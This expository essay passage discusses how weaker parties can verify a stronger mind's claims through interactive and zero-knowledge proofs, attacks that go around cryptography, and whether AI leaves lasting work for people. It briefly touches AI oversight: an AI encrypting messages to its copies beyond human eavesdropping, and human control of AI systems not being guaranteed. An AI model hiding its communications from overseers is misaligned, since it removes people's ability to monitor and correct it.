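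### Checking a stronger mind's work

A solution to a problem in NP serves as a certificate because anyone can check it quickly. Basu and Sabin give the example of a completed Sudoku grid. A weaker mind can therefore use certificates from a stronger mind that it does not trust. If a superintelligence claims that an assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula with a million variables, a cheap laptop can check the claim, whatever the superintelligence's motives.

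A claim that no solution exists is harder to check. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof that one of their formulas had no solution took up 200 terabytes. But a weak checker can avoid reading such a proof if it can ask the prover questions and toss coins. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims they differ. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the balls were identical, the friend would have less than one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

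In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to do this for 3-SAT. It begins by turning the formula into a polynomial $g$. The clause "x or y or not z", for example, becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)z$, which equals 0 if the clause fails and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the clauses together gives a polynomial that equals 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 for all others. The number of solutions is therefore

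$$N = \sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The sum has $2^n$ terms, far too many for the checker to add up. Instead, they do all the arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ larger than $2^n$, and proceed as follows:

1. The prover states $N$ and sends a polynomial $g_1(x)$, which is supposed to be the same sum with the first variable left as $x$.
2. The checker confirms that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=N$, picks a random number $r_1$ below $p$, and asks the prover to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way, with the first variable fixed at $r_1$.
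3. After $n$ rounds every variable has a fixed value, and the checker calculates $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ directly.

If $N$ is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong $g_1$ to pass the first test. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the random $r_1$ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, and so on until the checker calculates the last value and finds the lie. The chance of missing it is at most $nd/p$. For 100 variables, each in no more than 30 clauses, that is less than one in $10^{26}$. The method lets a weak mind check a strong one, but it doesn't reduce the prover's work, which may still take something like $2^{100}$ steps.

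Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These problems include deciding who wins a Hex position with perfect play, so an immensely strong player could convince a weak one that a position is won without playing out all the possibilities.

László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed, also in 1990, that a checker that can question two provers separately can verify more than it could with one. For example, it can verify who wins the generalised form of chess that provably takes exponential time. The provers can agree on their story beforehand, but they must not communicate during the questioning. So the checker needs two minds that it can keep apart, but they can be copies of each other with identical goals.

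Mathematicians already rely on machine-checked proofs. Lean, which both labs used for their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, checks proofs with a small core program that needs none of the ingenuity that went into finding them. But a person still has to read the formal statement. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's machine-checked lattice papers, warns that a theorem can pass the check without being equivalent to every published claim.

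A prover can even convince a checker without revealing how it reached the answer. In 2026, Google found a quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs fewer resources than earlier ones. It published a "zero-knowledge" proof that it had the design, without revealing the design, as *The Proof They Couldn't Publish* explains. If one-way functions exist, every claim with a short certificate has a proof of this kind.

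### Ways round the mathematics

An attacker seldom has to solve the hard problem. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in the mathematics of HAWK. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published designs, and eight designs failed. One was a voting system that would have let someone who bullied a voter find out how that person had voted. In all eight, the fault was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem, which itself remained unbroken.

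Gwern lists methods the National Security Agency has used, such as intercepting computers in the post to add bugging hardware, tapping cables between data centres, and obtaining keys by legal order. He concludes that whether one-way functions exist is often among the least important factors in a system's security. A stronger mind would presumably also be better at persuading an employee to hand over a password.

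Weaker minds also have no certificate that a cipher is secure. They trust it because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed, the same kind of evidence people had for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. HAWK had survived expert review too. In 2026 the defenders got their warnings partly because the companies with the strongest models chose to give them. Such warnings make people safer, but those who depend on them are relying on a stronger party's goodwill as well as on mathematics.

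Most disputes between people, companies or states have no short certificate, meaning a proof that a weaker mind could quickly check. Nobody can formally prove that a treaty is fair, that a drug will cause no harm in twenty years, or that an adviser has left out nothing important. A superintelligent lawyer could give its client a machine-checked proof that a contract's clauses are consistent, but the contract could still be a terrible deal for the client.

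Encryption also protects strong minds from weak ones. An AI system that encrypts messages to its copies would probably be safer from human eavesdroppers than people using encryption would be from it, because it would make fewer mistakes. Weaker parties may need private communication most when trying to form a coalition against a leader, who would otherwise learn of the plan in time to stop it.

But a weaker party can lose more than its secrets. Suppose a farmer encrypts every letter and bank record with a 256-bit key. A stronger neighbour cannot read them, but can still dam the river, buy the only road to market or demand the key at gunpoint. The neighbour may not want the key, since the land is worth just as much without it.

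## Do hard problems leave lasting work for people?

A stronger party has a reason to look after weaker ones if it needs their work. Nathan Myhrvold thinks hard problems will continue to require people's work, and his main example is NASA. In the early 1960s, the agency employed people as "computers" to do calculations for space missions by hand. Machines took over the arithmetic, but NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber those human computers. Each improvement in machines made new kinds of problems solvable, and people had to work out how to solve them.

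Myhrvold concluded in Scientific American that, because some problems will always be hard for computers, "at least for now" people who push back the boundary "need never fear for lack of work" and an "expanding universe of work" would remain beyond the reach of automation. In a lecture from the same year, *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Myhrvold (2018) predicted more cautiously that computers "may continue to need human help for some time".

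### Unsolved by whom?

The proofs of hardness apply to people as much as to machines. A 3-SAT formula too large for any computer to solve is also too large for a mathematician, so nobody will hire one to solve it. Complexity theory guarantees that some problems will remain unsolved, but lasting work for people requires problems that people can solve and machines can't, or can't solve as cheaply.

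Gwern points out that chess and Go are hard in the way Myhrvold describes, but programs still beat the best players at both. NASA kept hiring people because computers could not devise their own algorithms. The AI models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis devised their own, which is the kind of work Myhrvold expected to remain for people. We would have to measure whether people can still add something at the boundary.

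### When chess players stopped helping

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each position and which moves to examine more deeply.

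Kevin Kelly reports that in a similar tournament in 2014, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42, though these totals depend on how many of each entered. According to Gwern, human partners had stopped helping by 2018, so people stayed useful for perhaps two decades after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. People helped by catching the programs' mistakes, and this help became worthless once the programs stopped making mistakes a person could recognise.

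### Judgement in research

People might keep a role in research for longer, because somebody has to decide what to investigate. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this skill in *TasteVal* by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant described experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent carried them out, so programming ability made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

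The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the leading model nine months earlier would have been about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

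The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The problems also had a clear score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though that is too few problems to be sure of the effect.

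None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, and none of the experts' did either. Because the experts had to design their experiments without AI advice, the test does not show whether an expert working with AI would beat AI alone, which matters more for employment.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several more of its answers had seemed wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

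These problems call for known techniques and have answers that a computer can check. Much of the creative work in physics comes earlier, when someone chooses a question and turns it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people consider uninteresting. The agents also seem poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. These are impressions that Chandra and colleagues can't quantify.

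Larger comparisons give similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work that human researchers in the same fields went on to do, and finds that the proposals fall well short. But this comparison measures agreement with human choices, and an idea that nobody pursued may have been a good one. In *rTaste* (2026), most of the experiments AI models proposed were sound, but few opened a new direction. The study had no human group for comparison. People probably still choose research problems better than AI does, but the evidence is thin, and their advantage in designing experiments disappeared within a year.

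Automation may also remove the training that produces good judgement. Physicists used to assign problems like those in *TheoPhysEval* to beginners as first research projects. Chandra and colleagues think such problems are now suitable only as exercises.

### Working alongside a better machine

People can have useful work even if machines are better at everything. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the idea that who should do a task depends on how good each producer is at it relative to the other things it could do. Suppose computation and people can each make two goods, A and B.

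| One hour of | Makes this much A | Or this much B | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| A person's work | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Computation is 1,000 times better than a person at making A and 20 times better at making B. In an hour, the person can make either 1 unit of A or 5 units of B. Making the 5 units of B frees 0.05 hours of computation, which is enough to make 50 units of A, so the person should make B.

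In the same example, the price of computation limits the person's pay. A customer who wants 5 units of B can hire the person for an hour or buy 0.05 hours of computation, so the person can't charge more for that hour than the 0.05 hours of computation costs. If computation costs $400 an hour, the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If the price falls to $40, the limit falls to $2.

Cheaper computation would also lower the prices of A and B, so an hour's pay at the limit would still buy 5 units of B or 50 of A. But it would buy less of anything whose price did not fall, such as land, so a person with a comparative advantage could still be unable to pay rent.

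Noah Smith makes the hopeful case for human work in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, some computation could produce $1,000 of value by treating a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Engineering is the better use, so a human doctor treats the patient, even though the doctor produces only $200 of value. Smith expects computation to stay expensive however much of it there is, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. The example works only if computation remains scarce. If another data centre could supply the same computation for $500, someone would build it and use it to do the doctor's work as well.

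Smith clarified in 2026 that his argument holds only if something limits AI more than it limits people. Without such a limit, people could fare as horses did after motor vehicles arrived. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed because people had better uses for the land and labour that horses required. People and data centres both need energy and land, so he suggests laws to stop AI from using too much of either.

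### If there are always harder tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model something close to Myhrvold's expanding universe of work. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises exponentially.

If there is a most complex task, machines can eventually do it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh think there could be such a limit because the brain's computing power is finite. In their fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and machines can do every task after five.

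If tasks have no maximum complexity, there is always something left for people, but wages may collapse anyway. At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machine output makes the remaining human work more valuable. If it goes too fast, workers crowd into the remaining tasks before the economy has built enough machines to keep labour scarce. The values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations give these long-run results:

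| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | none, after a collapse |

An endless supply of tasks is therefore not enough to protect wages. The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Even when only 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, wages in that simulation peak after about ten years and then fall.

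The model also assumes that people can do tasks of any complexity, which complexity theory gives no reason to believe. Korinek and Suh offer a more plausible interpretation, in which society chooses to keep some tasks for people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers.

### If computation can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy and advancing science, and "supplementary" if it can, which may include hospitality, live performance and academic economics.

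In Restrepo's model, computation eventually does all the kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may still do some supplementary work alone, because computation has more valuable uses elsewhere. Either way, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the computation that would replace them, as with goods A and B. Smith expects that cost to keep rising as society gets richer, but in Restrepo's model the price of computation settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing even though the economy continues to grow.

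Let $H$ be the computation needed to replace everyone's work and $Q$ the computation available. Labour's share of total income can't exceed

$$\frac{H}{Q+H}.$$

Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a human brain and $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers combined. If replacing a worker takes as much computation as a brain performs, $H$ for eight billion people is between $8\times10^{25}$ and $8\times10^{27}$. The world's computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, and perhaps 8 million-fold, before this limit fell to one half. After another thousandfold increase, the limit would be about 0.1%.

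A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without AI, since they could always set up a separate zone and produce as before. But that zone would need land and energy, and might have to compete with AI for them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation at all. Moving from today's partial automation to full automation could still make workers poorer.

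They also expect the change to be slow, because doing a task with AI can cost far more than hiring a person. They cite a study estimating that, for computer-vision tasks machines could already do, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of automation may therefore preserve more jobs than computational hardness does.

### Work that doesn't depend on being better

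Some people will have work because customers want a person to do it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian give the example of athletes, whose effort and struggle are part of what spectators pay for. Chess audiences likewise still follow human champions who would lose to a program on a phone. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs" of this kind could keep wages growing even once machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference extends very far. He asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport.

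Accountability may preserve other jobs. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence or go to prison, but a program can't be punished in these ways. Lawmakers can require a human signature for as long as they like. But one engineer could sign thousands of designs, and if she can't check them, her only role is to take the blame when one fails.

Jobs that survive may also pay less. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes every job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays, talks to patients and manages staff. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian cite earlier work by Autor and Thompson, which found that wages fall when automation mainly replaces workers' most expert tasks. If AI solves the hard problems and leaves people the rest of the job, more people will be able to do what remains.

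Choosing goals is the role that people have the strongest reason to keep. After an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, Smith wrote on Noahpinion that he did not expect mass job losses among mathematicians. His reasons do not require mathematicians to be better than AI at solving problems. Mathematicians have tenure and teach, and people will want to understand AI's results. Most importantly, he thinks, somebody has to tell AI which mathematics people want and why.

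But a handful of owners could choose the goals for millions of AI systems, so this role need not employ many people. It also lasts only while people control the systems, and having jobs doesn't guarantee that they will. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in the future he describes they "would not be missed". Such workers can't gain much by going on strike, even if they have pleasant jobs and good incomes.
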